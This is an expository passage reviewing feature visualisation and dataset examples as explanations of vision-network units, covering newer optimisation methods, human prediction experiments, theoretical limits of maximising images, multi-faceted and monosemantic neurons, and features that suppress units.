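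Averaged over classes, path similarity was close to 0 in roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. In many early and middle layers, cat visualisations were no more similar to photographs of cats than photographs of flowers, aeroplanes or pizzas were. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues accept that a good visualisation could differ from photographs in low-level features, but they argue that it should still match photographs in the middle and later layers, which respond to parts of objects and more complex concepts.

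This is strong evidence that these visualisations do not show how the network processes photographs. It is less clear how far the result applies to hidden units such as 143, because the test covered only last-layer units and focused on one network and one visualisation method.

The check may also penalise an image that shows only causes, because it compares all the activations in a layer, including those that have no effect on the unit. Photographs of cats resemble one another partly because they often include other things, such as sofas. An image without these correlates would be somewhat less similar to the photographs even if the unit responded to it normally. But this is unlikely to explain the whole result, since the causes alone should make a cat visualisation more similar to photographs of cats than a photograph of a pizza is.

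Geirhos and colleagues describe the check as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a method. Passing it would not show that a method separates causes from correlates, because ordinary photographs have an average score of 1 by definition and contain both. The researchers also showed that someone can build a network whose visualisations are unrelated to how its units respond to photographs, with almost no loss of accuracy.

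### Newer methods

More recent methods are designed to make optimised images more natural. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MACO, which treats an image as a sum of wave patterns. It fixes the strength of each wave at a level typical of photographs, so the program can change only how the waves line up.

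Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested such images on ResNet-50 in *VITAL*. The network assigned only 29 per cent of MACO's images to the class they were optimised for, and 21 per cent of images made with a version of the 2017 method. Its top predictions for one MACO image of a Maltese dog were "silky terrier" and "coral reef". While maximising the score for one class, the program can still draw things that raise the scores of other classes even more.

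VITAL starts with 50 reference images, such as crops of photographs that strongly activate a hidden unit. Rather than maximising an activation, it adjusts a new image until the activations in earlier channels have a similar distribution to those from the reference images. The program compares two sets of activations by sorting both and measuring the difference at each rank. This makes a pattern less likely to repeat across the image unless it also repeats in photographs. ResNet-50 assigned 99.9 per cent of the resulting class images to the intended class.

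But matching photographs also brings in features that only correlate with the unit's firing. Görgün and colleagues give the example of grass, which may activate earlier channels in many photographs of birds but should be irrelevant to a unit for beaks. They therefore weight each activation by its relevance to the unit, which they calculate using layer-wise relevance propagation, an attribution method that works backwards through the network.

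When VITAL applied its relevance scores to "agaric", a class of mushroom, the image concentrated on the cap and the colour of the spore print. VITAL notes that people also use other parts, such as the stem, to recognise a mushroom, so removing parts scored as irrelevant can make an image harder to interpret. The method uses these scores to separate causes from correlates, so the result depends on how accurate they are.

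Zhou, Luo and colleagues take another approach, using a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Their method, EnergyDPS, steers the model towards images that activate the unit. It aims to draw samples from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(βf(x))

Here p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, and β sets how much the activation counts. They prove that no other distribution with the same average activation is closer to that of natural images, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They compared EnergyDPS with MACO on 100 units of a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO averaged 1.92.

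The formula also preserves correlates. It multiplies the probability of every image with the same activation by the same factor, so those images keep their natural proportions. In the example of 1,000 images, 99 per cent of the samples with eyes would therefore also show a head outline, whatever the value of β, even for the unit that depends only on eyes. A weaker natural-image prior would make it easier to see that the outline is irrelevant, but would bring back the noise. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior may also miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

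The main tests of VITAL and EnergyDPS measured how realistic and recognisable their images were. *Feature Accentuation* reports that accentuated images pass the path check, but the penalty that keeps them close to a photograph makes passing easier. VITAL would have a similar advantage because it directly matches activations from real images.

### Optimised images as hypotheses

Optimised images can still suggest what to test. Someone who sees nine animal faces may not think of testing the snout until an optimised image shows one on its own. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to explore ideas but not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods, including dataset examples. They also prove that a function's maximum may reveal little about its other values.

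This is close to how *Feature Visualization* treats unit 143, using dataset examples to check an idea that came from optimised images. It also acknowledges that feature visualisation alone will never give a completely satisfactory understanding. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that what researchers observe in a network depends partly on how they measure it. They cite feature visualisation as a method that can produce compelling structure only weakly connected to the network's computation.

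Dataset examples and optimised images are most useful together when they have different faults. Dataset examples contain whatever tends to occur together in photographs, while lightly constrained optimised images contain artefacts of the optimisation. A snout that appears in both is less likely to result from either fault. Agreement is weaker evidence when the optimised image comes from a generator trained on similar photographs, because the generator may have learned the same correlations. VITAL's reference images for a hidden unit are crops of dataset examples, so its visualisation may well show the same features.

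## Whether people can predict the effect of a change from these images

If a picture shows someone what makes a unit fire, they should be able to predict how an edit to an image will change the unit's activation. Someone who has learnt that a unit depends on a dog's eyes should expect its activation to fall when a patch covers the eyes, and to stay about the same when the patch covers the tail. Researchers can therefore test whether feature visualisations show what causes a unit to fire by showing them to people, asking for predictions and comparing the answers with the network's activations. A correct prediction does not prove that someone knows the cause, because people can often get the right answer in other ways.

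### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues were the first to test such predictions for units in the middle of a network. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit of InceptionV1 strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These reference images were either all feature visualisations or all dataset examples. Participants also saw two new photographs, one from the top of the unit's activation ranking and one from the bottom, and had to pick the one that activated the unit strongly.

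Ten participants averaged 82 per cent accuracy with feature visualisations and 92 per cent with dataset examples, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With no reference images, they were close to chance. A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of images shown. With one strongly activating image, accuracy was 64 per cent for a feature visualisation (65 in the paper's abstract) and 73 per cent for a dataset example. With all eighteen images, it was 72 per cent for feature visualisations and 91 per cent for dataset examples. People who already knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't.

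This task does not test whether a viewer knows what causes the unit to fire, because the two photographs differ in almost every respect and a feature that merely correlates with the cause can identify the right one. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, suppose a unit depends only on eyes but a viewer believes it depends on the outline of a head. The viewer picks the photograph with an outline, or guesses if both or neither have one. An outline appears in 480 of the 485 images that make the unit fire and is missing from 500 of the 515 that don't. The viewer is therefore right (480/485 + 500/515) ÷ 2 ≈ 98 per cent of the time, despite being wrong about the cause.

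Correlates may also partly explain why dataset examples did better. If the reference and test images are both photographs, they share whatever tends to occur together in photographs. Borowski and colleagues considered the objection that this was unfair to feature visualisations, and replied that the purpose of an explanation is to show how units behave on natural images. Another reason, Geirhos and colleagues suggest, is that the network processes visualisations differently from photographs in most of its layers.

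Participants can even succeed without working out what the unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) kept the weakly activating reference images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of each unit's ranking, which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy should have dropped to 50 per cent, the level expected from guessing, but it was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a set of patches). Participants could apparently rule out the photograph that looked more like the weakly activating images. In an earlier experiment with the normal reference images, accuracy was 83 per cent for ResNet-50 and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32. The gain over the new baselines was therefore larger for ViT-B/32 (about 26 percentage points) than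 for ResNet-50 (about 23).

In that earlier experiment, a much larger version of the same task, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks (*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*). Participants were about 80 per cent accurate with dataset examples, and less accurate with feature visualisations in every network. Units in larger and newer networks were no easier to predict than those in InceptionV1, even when the networks had been trained on hundreds of millions of images.

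For two of the networks, the researchers also made the choice slightly harder by taking the test photographs from less extreme points in the ranking, starting at the 99th percentile. Out of a million photographs, 10,000 would activate the unit more strongly than one at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell almost to chance with feature visualisations and also dropped sharply with dataset examples. The reference images helped people mainly with the most extreme cases.

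### Predicting the effect of a covered patch

Comparing two edited copies of one photograph is closer to the causal question, because the dog, the background and the light are the same in both. Zimmermann and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2021. They prepared each question as follows:

1. Take a photograph that activates the unit very strongly.
2. Cover part of it with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, try every position and record the activation each time.
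3. Keep the copy with the lowest activation and the copy with the highest.
4. Show the original and both copies to a participant, usually with nine reference images, and ask which copy activates the unit more.

Each square was 40 per cent as wide as the photograph and covered 16 per cent of its area. The experiment covered 18 units from InceptionV1, two from each of nine layers. The participants were 323 crowdworkers and two experts, who were the paper's first two authors. The analysis included 50 crowdworkers in each of five conditions, all of whom had passed attention checks. Each crowdworker answered 18 main questions and saw only one kind of reference image.

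| Condition | Reference images | Crowdworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | nine feature visualisations | 67% |
| Natural | nine dataset examples | 66–67% |
| Mixed | five dataset examples and four feature visualisations | 66–67% |
| Blurred | nine dataset examples, blurred except for one important patch | 66–67% |
| None | none | 60% |

The paper's abstract gives 68 per cent for feature visualisations. Participants did significantly better with any of the four kinds of reference image than with none, but no kind was significantly better than another. The improvement from 60 to 67 per cent is about one more correct answer in 18 questions. The two experts scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness or inexperience is unlikely to explain the low scores.

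People could do nearly as well by following a simple rule that ignored the unit. Choosing the copy in which the square hid less of the main object gave the right answer 63 per cent of the time, as did choosing the copy in which it hid a more uniform area, such as blue sky. For the first rule, three of the researchers judged which object was the main one, and a simulated coin toss decided the 58 of 180 questions that had no clear answer. When Zimmermann and colleagues used the three researchers' majority vote instead of averaging their separate scores, the rule scored 70 per cent, higher than the crowdworkers' average with any reference images.

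The pattern of answers suggests that participants partly followed such rules. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Average agreement between participants, corrected for chance, was at most 0.40. If chance agreement is 50 per cent, that corresponds to two people giving the same answer to 70 per cent of questions. Participants who saw feature visualisations agreed relatively little with one another. Of the rules compared with participants' answers, the one that best matched them was to keep visible the area people would be most likely to look at.

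Accuracy depended more on the unit than on the kind of reference image. For most units it was close to or just above chance, and for one unit in the second of the nine layers it was clearly below chance. A unit in the eighth layer was much easier to predict. It seemed to respond to yellow and black together, a pattern viewers could easily see in both the reference images and the test photographs.

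Questions also tended to be easier when the two squares had very different effects. If the original activation is 10 and the copies have activations of 9 and 3, they differ by 60 per cent of the original activation. If the copies have activations of 9 and 8, they differ by only 10 per cent, and someone who understood the unit could still choose the wrong copy.

### Why the squares could not separate eyes from heads

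A square of 90 by 90 pixels is too large for many of the most important questions. The dog's head in the earlier example of overlap filled a square of 96 by 96 pixels, with both eyes inside a block of 64 by 64. A square centred on the head would cover both eyes and 8,100 of the head's 9,216 pixels, or 88 per cent. The activation would fall sharply whether the unit depended on the eyes, the snout or the whole head. The other copy would probably have its square on the background, where it would have little effect on the activation. Viewers with different theories of the unit would therefore choose the same copy, as would someone with no theory who simply chose the copy that showed more of the dog.

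Equal accuracy also does not make dataset examples evidence of a cause. If all nine examples show dogs' heads, a viewer learns to keep the head visible, which is enough for a correct answer even if the unit depends only on the eyes. The examples do not separate the eyes from the rest of the head, and neither does a feature visualisation that shows a head. The experiment measured whether the pictures helped people find an important region, and they all did so about equally well.

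Feature visualisations could still contain causal information despite the low scores. A viewer has to notice the relevant pattern, recognise it in a photograph and judge how much of it each square hides, and can fail at any of these steps even when the image is accurate. In each blurred image, the only sharp patch was the one that kept the activation highest when everything else was blurred. These images showed participants an important region, but participants did no better with them than with the other kinds of image. This suggests that even accurate information about the region was hard to use in this task.

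A stronger objection to the experiment would be that the squares disrupted the network. Zimmermann and colleagues checked this by comparing the network's five most probable classes before and after covering part of the photograph, and found agreement in 97.8 per cent of cases. The network's classification therefore seldom changed much, although an individual unit could still have responded to a square's edges.

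### A repeat with different pictures and different squares

Fel and colleagues repeated the occlusion experiment with MACO, their method for making more natural visualisations. They used output units from three networks (VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer). Each unit stood for a class, such as peacock, broccoli or Bernese mountain dog.

In a pilot with 42 people, Fel and colleagues placed the squares as in the 2021 experiment. Participants who saw no reference images were right 83 per cent of the time, because the less harmful square often landed on the background. For the main experiment, they therefore moved that square onto an object of another class or a different part of the same object. This made it harder to answer correctly just by choosing the image that left the most obvious object visible.

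Among 174 participants, MACO visualisations significantly improved accuracy compared with no images, but visualisations made by the 2017 method did not. The odds of a correct answer, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, were about 2.5 times as high with MACO images as with no images, and twice as high with a version that faded out the less important areas. Multiplying the odds by 2.5 would raise a person's accuracy from 60 per cent to 79 per cent.

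Optimised images can therefore help people predict the effect of an edit, and the weak result in 2021 may be partly due to the method that produced the images. But the task is easier for class units than for hidden units, which have no class to recognise. Someone who recognises a peacock in the visualisation can choose the copy that hides less of the peacock, without knowing whether the network relies on its neck or its tail. Fel and colleagues also did not test dataset examples, so their experiment does not show that MACO's images are more useful than photographs.

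### Accentuated photographs

*Feature Accentuation* tested whether an accentuated version of a photograph helps people when the photograph strongly activates a unit but does not resemble the unit's top dataset example.

The experiment covered 50 units in one layer of InceptionV1, with nearly 100 participants in each condition. For each unit, the researchers selected a photo crop that was among the 1,000 that activated the unit most strongly, but that the layer represented very differently from the top example. Participants chose between two other crops. The layer represented both as similar to the selected crop, but one activated the unit strongly and the other didn't activate it at all. This is fairer than comparing the top and bottom of a ranking, because the two options have more in common.

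| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Standard error | Units on which it did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 5.05 | 17 |
| Top dataset example | 55.9% | 5.04 | 14 |
| Accentuated photograph | 58.4% | 4.98 | 22 |

The paper reports p = .021 from a two-sample t-test in favour of accentuation, but neither its main text nor its appendix specifies which two conditions were compared. The standard errors in the table do not support such a low value, whether accentuation is compared with dataset examples or with no explanation. The difference between accentuation and dataset examples is 2.5 points, with a standard error of √(4.98² + 5.04²) ≈ 7.1. The difference between accentuation and no explanation is 8.1 points, which is only 1.1 standard errors. The test may have used the data differently, for example by comparing participants instead of units. As published, the results are weak evidence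 that accentuation is better than a dataset example.

Because the two crops came from different photographs, participants were not predicting the effect of an edit, so even a clear advantage would not have answered the causal question.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In two recent studies, researchers asked people what a visualisation means or where a unit responds. In the first, Görgün and colleagues asked 58 people to rate how well visualisations matched a given word or a hidden unit's reference photographs, and to describe the visualisations in their own words. Images made with VITAL did better than those made with MACO. But a visualisation could also match the photographs better if it included something that often appears with the feature, such as grass for a beak unit.

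The second study comes closer to testing predictions about an edit. Colin and colleagues analysed 13,400 responses from 377 people about sparse autoencoder units from six vision transformers. For each unit, participants saw a MACO visualisation and nine dataset examples with heatmaps. In one task, they clicked where in a new photograph they thought the unit would respond. The researchers scored each click against a heatmap from RISE, an attribution method that hides random parts of an image and measures the effect. A click on a place of average importance scored 50, and a click on the most important place scored 100.

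The median scores for the six networks ranged from 71 to 86, so people could usually find an area that mattered. But a click between a dog's eyes could score well whether the viewer was thinking of eyes or a whole face. Everyone saw all three kinds of picture together, so the scores also don't show how much the visualisations contributed.

In the other task, participants described what a unit represented and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2's units, with an average rating of 3.68 out of 5, but DINOv2 had the lowest score for clicks and the least agreement between descriptions of the six networks. Confidence is therefore a poor sign that someone has understood a unit.

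Colin and colleagues used a model that compares text with images to score how well each description matched crops from the unit's top dataset examples. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The description "dog's face" could score highly on both measures even if the unit depended only on the eyes, since the crops would show faces and many people would mention them.

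Automated scores have the same limitation. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants in the task of choosing between two photographs with a measure of how similar images look. The resulting score correlates well with human accuracy, and researchers can calculate it for far more units than they could test with people. But it only estimates how easily someone could pick out another strongly activating photograph. If a unit's strongest images all show dogs' heads, the score would be the same whether the unit depends on the eyes, the fur or the whole head.

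## What the strongest responses leave out

Feature visualisations and top dataset examples are both images that activate a unit near the top of its range. Such an image can show a real cause of the unit's firing and still reveal little about how the unit responds to other images, which may contain different causes or things that stop it from firing.

### Two units with the same extremes

Suppose images differ only in x, the share of a dog's eyes that is visible. Unit A calculates max(0, 2x − 1) and unit B calculates min(1, 2x):

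| Share of the eyes visible (x) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Unit B | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units reach their minimum with the eyes hidden and their maximum with the eyes fully visible, so the same picture could illustrate both. With half of the eyes visible, A doesn't fire and B fires at full strength. Someone who knows only the extremes has to guess the same value, g, for both units at this point. The guess is wrong by g for A and by 1 − g for B, so at least one error is 0.5 or more. Each unit also reaches one of its extremes at other values of x, but giving the flat parts of the response curves a slight slope would remove these ties and barely change the gap between the units.

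Geirhos and colleagues use pairs of functions with this shape to prove two theorems. They assume that the viewer knows more than any real visualisation provides, namely the exact inputs with the lowest and highest activations, and both activations:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

A rule D, which could be a person's judgement or a program, turns these four items into a predicted activation for every input. Theorem 1 concerns the size of the error. For every rule D and every unit f, there is a unit f′ of the same general type with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

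max over x of |f′(x) − D's prediction for x| ≥ (f_max − f_min)/2

Always guessing the midpoint between the lowest and highest activations keeps every error within half the range. By Theorem 1, no rule can guarantee a smaller error.

Theorem 2 concerns an easier question, whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Let m be the midpoint. Unless f is constant, there is again a unit f′ with the same extremes, and at least one input x for which

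1[f′(x) > m] ≠ 1[D's prediction for x > m]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. In other words, the rule puts at least one activation on the wrong side of the midpoint.

Extra knowledge about the unit helps surprisingly little. The table shows what the two extremes can guarantee for different types of function:

| What the viewer knows about f | Can the extremes predict f(x), even roughly? | Can they tell if f(x) is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
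|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only that it is a neural network | no | no |
| It is a neural network trained to minimise its error | no | no |
| Its rate of change never exceeds a known limit L | no | only if L is small |
| It is piecewise affine (made of straight pieces, like A and B) | no | no |
| It is monotonic (always moves in one direction, or stays level, as inputs rise) | no | no |
| It is convex (a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph) | no | no |
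| It is affine with several inputs (a weighted sum plus a constant) | no | no |
| It is affine with one input (a straight line) | yes | yes |
| It is constant | yes | yes |

The row for piecewise affine functions matters most here, because any unit built only from weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise affine. Convexity helps slightly, reducing the unavoidable error proved by Geirhos and colleagues from half of the range to a quarter.

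Images that give a unit's highest and lowest outputs may not show a viewer what the unit computes, even if it computes only a weighted sum of two features. Let e be 1 if an image shows a dog's eyes and 0 otherwise, and let c be 1 if it shows a car wheel and 0 otherwise. Suppose one unit calculates e, so it responds only to eyes, and another calculates 1 − c, so it responds only to the absence of a wheel. An image with eyes and no wheel gives both units their maximum of 1, and an image with a wheel and no eyes gives both their minimum of 0. The units differ on an image with both eyes and a wheel, where the first outputs 1 and the second outputs 0.

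This case depends on the limits on the inputs. Geirhos and colleagues note that adding a penalty during optimisation could make predictions for affine functions reliable. That fits the earlier result for first-layer units, whose penalised visualisations are pictures of their weights, but it doesn't extend to deeper units.

### How far this applies to trained units

The theorems are worst-case results, and real units may be far more regular. A "no" in the table means that for nearly every function there is another with the same extremes that the viewer would get badly wrong. The theorems don't show that training tends to produce such pairs. They also measure error at the single worst input, so a prediction could fail there and still be nearly right for every photograph in a dataset.

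The result in the row for trained networks is also weaker than it looks. It covers any network that fits some dataset as well as possible, and the proof uses a dataset constructed to suit each function, so it doesn't establish what happens when a network learns from ImageNet.

Geirhos and colleagues reply that their counterexamples are very simple functions, which ordinary training could easily learn. But they accept that nobody knows how often training learns such functions, and they leave as an open problem which functions it tends to produce on realistic data. They also see no conflict with the experiments in which people predicted activations better than chance, because a viewer's assumptions may happen to suit a particular unit. Those experiments are some evidence of regularity, but a viewer cannot know in advance which units will fit their assumptions.

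Someone who controls the network can certainly create the problem on purpose. In one layer of ResNet-50, Geirhos and colleagues added a second term to each unit's output:

new activation = y + max(0, s − t)

Here y is the original activation, s is the response of an extra filter, and t is a threshold too high for natural images to reach, so the second term is zero for photographs. Optimised images usually produce much larger activations than photographs. They can therefore cross the threshold, and the optimiser then produces an image that the extra filter favours. With this change, all 512 units in the layer had nearly identical visualisations, while the network's accuracy on validation photographs stayed the same. The deception was deliberate, so the result shows what a visualisation can miss but doesn't establish what visualisations usually miss.

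The theoretical difficulty applies to photographs as well as optimised images. Two piecewise affine functions can have the same five or ten highest peaks and still behave very differently, even close to those peaks.

### Units with several causes

A unit's activation can also peak for quite different kinds of input, called facets. Unit 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. When *Feature Visualization* rewarded a set of optimised images for differing from one another, the images showed cats, foxes and cars, which are three facets of the unit.

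One facet of a unit can hide the others. Suppose a cat's face adds 10 to a channel's map wherever it appears, a fox's face adds 9.5 and a car body adds 9. The average over the map is highest when cats' faces fill the image, so an optimiser that finds the best image produces only cats' faces. If the dataset has enough close-ups of cats, all nine top examples will be cats too. Cats' faces do cause this unit to fire, and painting over one would lower the activation, but it would be wrong to conclude that a cat is necessary, since the unit responds 90 per cent as strongly to a car.

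Diverse optimised images can show several facets of a unit, but they don't separate them cleanly. For unit 9 in layer mixed5a, they showed several kinds of ball, though *Feature Visualization* notes that a viewer might want footballs separated from golf or tennis balls. It describes two alternatives that begin with photographs. Wei and colleagues grouped the activations from training images and optimised an image for the centre of each group. Nguyen, Yosinski and their collaborators started optimisation from varied photographs, with limited success. Both methods can separate facets more naturally, but they depend on which facets the dataset contains.

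A search for facets can disprove the claim that a unit responds to only one kind of thing, but it can't prove it. An image of a car that strongly activates the unit refutes the claim that only animals do. Even if ten more optimised images all show animals, the unit may still have a facet the search missed.

### Whether most neurons have one job

In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that units like the cat-and-car unit had been misread. Until recently, many researchers had taken such units as evidence that networks routinely pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

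Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons extending from one pattern to neighbouring ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would probably call them unrelated. Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and found that the least understandable neurons had grown into adjacent concepts rather than arbitrary ones.

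The 90 per cent estimate depends on how far down the range of activations the researcher looks and on what counts as one function. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds, more weakly, to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Its top examples would not show that it responds more broadly to ships and the technology of the period.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), suggests that weak responses often matter little. They set the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations to zero in the expert layers of another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also found that most neurons had either one role or one that dominated their effects, although some had several distinct roles.

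Other models rely more on their weaker activations. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured what share of their neurons 23 models had to keep for each token (a word or part of a word) to stop the loss rising by more than 2.9 per cent. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 per cent and the largest 21.5 per cent. inneratom-ai plans a separate test of Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate, so for now the evidence for that figure comes from Goodfire's own audits.

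A neuron can also affect the model's output in one way but have several causes in the input. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons contribute to a language model's output and found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" both when a prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel, though the two prompts have little else in common.

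All this makes it less likely, at least in the models studied, that a typical neuron fires for a reason wholly unrelated to what its top examples show. It doesn't settle whether a dog-head unit depends on eyes, fur or the outline of a head, because all three are consistent with detecting dogs' heads. And if a unit's positive and negative activations serve different functions, the images with the highest activations illustrate only the positive one.

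### Features that stop a unit from firing

The causes in a picture are usually things the viewer can see, but a unit can also fire partly because something is missing. Hesse and colleagues define an encoded absence by comparing the same image with and without a feature C. In simplified notation, a unit f encodes the absence of C in image x if

f(x with C) < f(x without C)

Two weights are enough to produce this effect. Suppose an earlier unit p fires on an Irish setter's snout and another, q, fires on a spaniel's snout. A later unit gives p a weight of 1 and q a weight of −1, so its activation is max(0, p − q):

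| Setter's snout (p) | Spaniel's snout (q) | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

An optimised image for this unit would show a setter's snout and no spaniel, because adding a spaniel would lower the activation. The top photographs would show setters for the same reason, so a viewer could not learn from either the image or the photographs that spaniels affect the unit.

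The unit needs some positive input to fire, but that input could come from the bias rather than from another feature. A unit that calculates max(0, 1 − q) fires on every image without a spaniel's snout, so its top examples might include a teapot, a beach and a bus, and a viewer would not be able to tell what they have in common.

Hesse and colleagues showed that a network can learn to encode the absence of a feature without being designed to. They generated 20,000 small images, each containing 8 to 12 coloured pixels that were not green, and added one green pixel to half of them. A two-layer network learned to tell the two groups apart. Its output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight from a channel that responded to red and blue, and a negative weight from a channel that responded to green.

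The most activating patches for that output showed only red and blue pixels, which appeared equally often in both groups. The green pixel, the only feature that distinguished the groups, appeared in the least activating patch. When Hesse and colleagues added a green pixel to images without one, the output's average activation fell from 0.22 to −0.11. The network did not always learn the task, so they trained it five times and reported the best result.

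### Pasting suppressing patches into top images

To look for encoded absences in real classifiers, Hesse and colleagues started with the images that activated each unit most. The procedure for each channel in the final convolutional layer of VGG19 and ResNet-50 was as follows:

1. Find the 100 validation photographs with the highest average activation.
2. Slide a window of 48 by 48 pixels across the validation photographs and find the patches with the lowest activation.
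3. Paste one of the eight lowest patches into a random corner of each top photograph.
4. Measure the activation again, and compare it with the result for a random patch.

They did the same for neurons in a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, but used the lowest activation at any position instead of the average. The table gives the mean over all channels or neurons:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
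|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

A random patch is the right comparison because it also introduces sharp edges and covers part of the photograph. In VGG19, the least activating patch lowered the activation by 1.74 more than a random patch did, or 58 per cent of the original value. In ResNet-50, it lowered the activation by 0.13 more, or 72 per cent. The patch covers only about 5 per cent of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

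The test also confirms that NOT in Mu and Andreas's formulas is a poor indicator of what suppresses a unit. Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches showing the concepts that these formulas exclude. For the VGG19 channels with such a formula, the average activation was 2.51, compared with 2.53 with a random patch. In ResNet-50, both averages were 0.15.

Suppression also appeared in earlier layers of ResNet-50. In the first of its four main stages, the average was 0.02 with a least activating patch and 0.07 with a random patch. The relative difference was smaller in the two middle stages, where the averages were 0.38 against 0.45 and 0.18 against 0.24.

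In the final layers, the least activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of ResNet-50's 2,048 and 615 of the transformer's 768 neurons. This is less surprising than it sounds because the experiment chose the most suppressive patches for each channel from about 7.2 million, taken from 50,000 photographs with windows 16 pixels apart. The result shows that nearly every channel has something that can suppress it, but not how often such things appear in ordinary photographs.

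The drop may also come from both a weaker response to the dog and strongly negative entries in the patch's own corner of the map. The averages include negative values, so those entries can lower them even if the response to the dog elsewhere in the image stays the same. If a ReLU then turned those entries into zeros, much of the effect would disappear. The averages alone do not show how much each source contributes.

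A second experiment tested whether suppression affects the network's answers. For each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, Hesse and colleagues identified the most important channel in the penultimate layer, then pasted that channel's eight least activating patches along the photograph's border. This changed the answer in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for random patches. But the patches also showed objects of other classes, which could have raised the scores for those classes directly. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the least activating patches changed 8.2 per cent of answers and random patches changed 3.5 per cent. Suppression alone therefore changes some answers, but far fewer than the first result suggests.

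Encoded absences may be especially useful for telling similar breeds apart. One channel important for the Border collie class activated most on parts of Border collies and least on parts of Leonbergers, a much larger long-haired breed. Hesse and colleagues saw this pattern repeatedly among channels that mattered for a particular class. Their published examples are tidier than the underlying data, because they hand-picked three patches from each set of eight, and some full sets showed several unrelated suppressing features.

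### How to find what is missing

The most direct way to find suppressing features is to reverse the usual search:

x̂ = argmin f(x)

Here f is the activation before the ReLU. After the ReLU, every suppressed activation is zero, so the program could not distinguish weak suppression from strong. For the setter unit, the minimising image should show a spaniel's snout. *Feature Visualization* had already shown minimising images like this in 2017, and Hesse and colleagues' contribution was to interpret them as evidence of encoded absences. In most of their experiments, they searched for patches of photographs instead of optimising an image from noise.

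A minimising image has the same weakness as a maximising one, since it shows the strongest suppressor and can hide the others. Looking at both doesn't remove the theoretical problem, because the theorems already apply to a viewer who knows both extremes. A low activation also doesn't always mean suppression. Some networks replace the ReLU with a function that passes negative values to the next layer, and in those networks a negative activation could indicate that a feature is present.

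Attribution can find suppressing features too, but only in images that contain them. Hesse and colleagues therefore calculate the attribution for "Irish setter" on photographs of other classes. If a spaniel's snout counts against "Irish setter", it should receive a negative score. The same approach works for a hidden unit, provided the photographs are varied enough to include whatever suppresses it.

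Running every class against photographs of every other class would take too long for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so Hesse and colleagues calculated attributions only for ten photographs containing each channel's least activating patches. The average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for random photographs. The random figure is high because attribution is noisy and because random photographs may also contain suppressing features. A negative score is therefore a reason to test a feature, but Hesse and colleagues accept that it doesn't guarantee an encoded absence.

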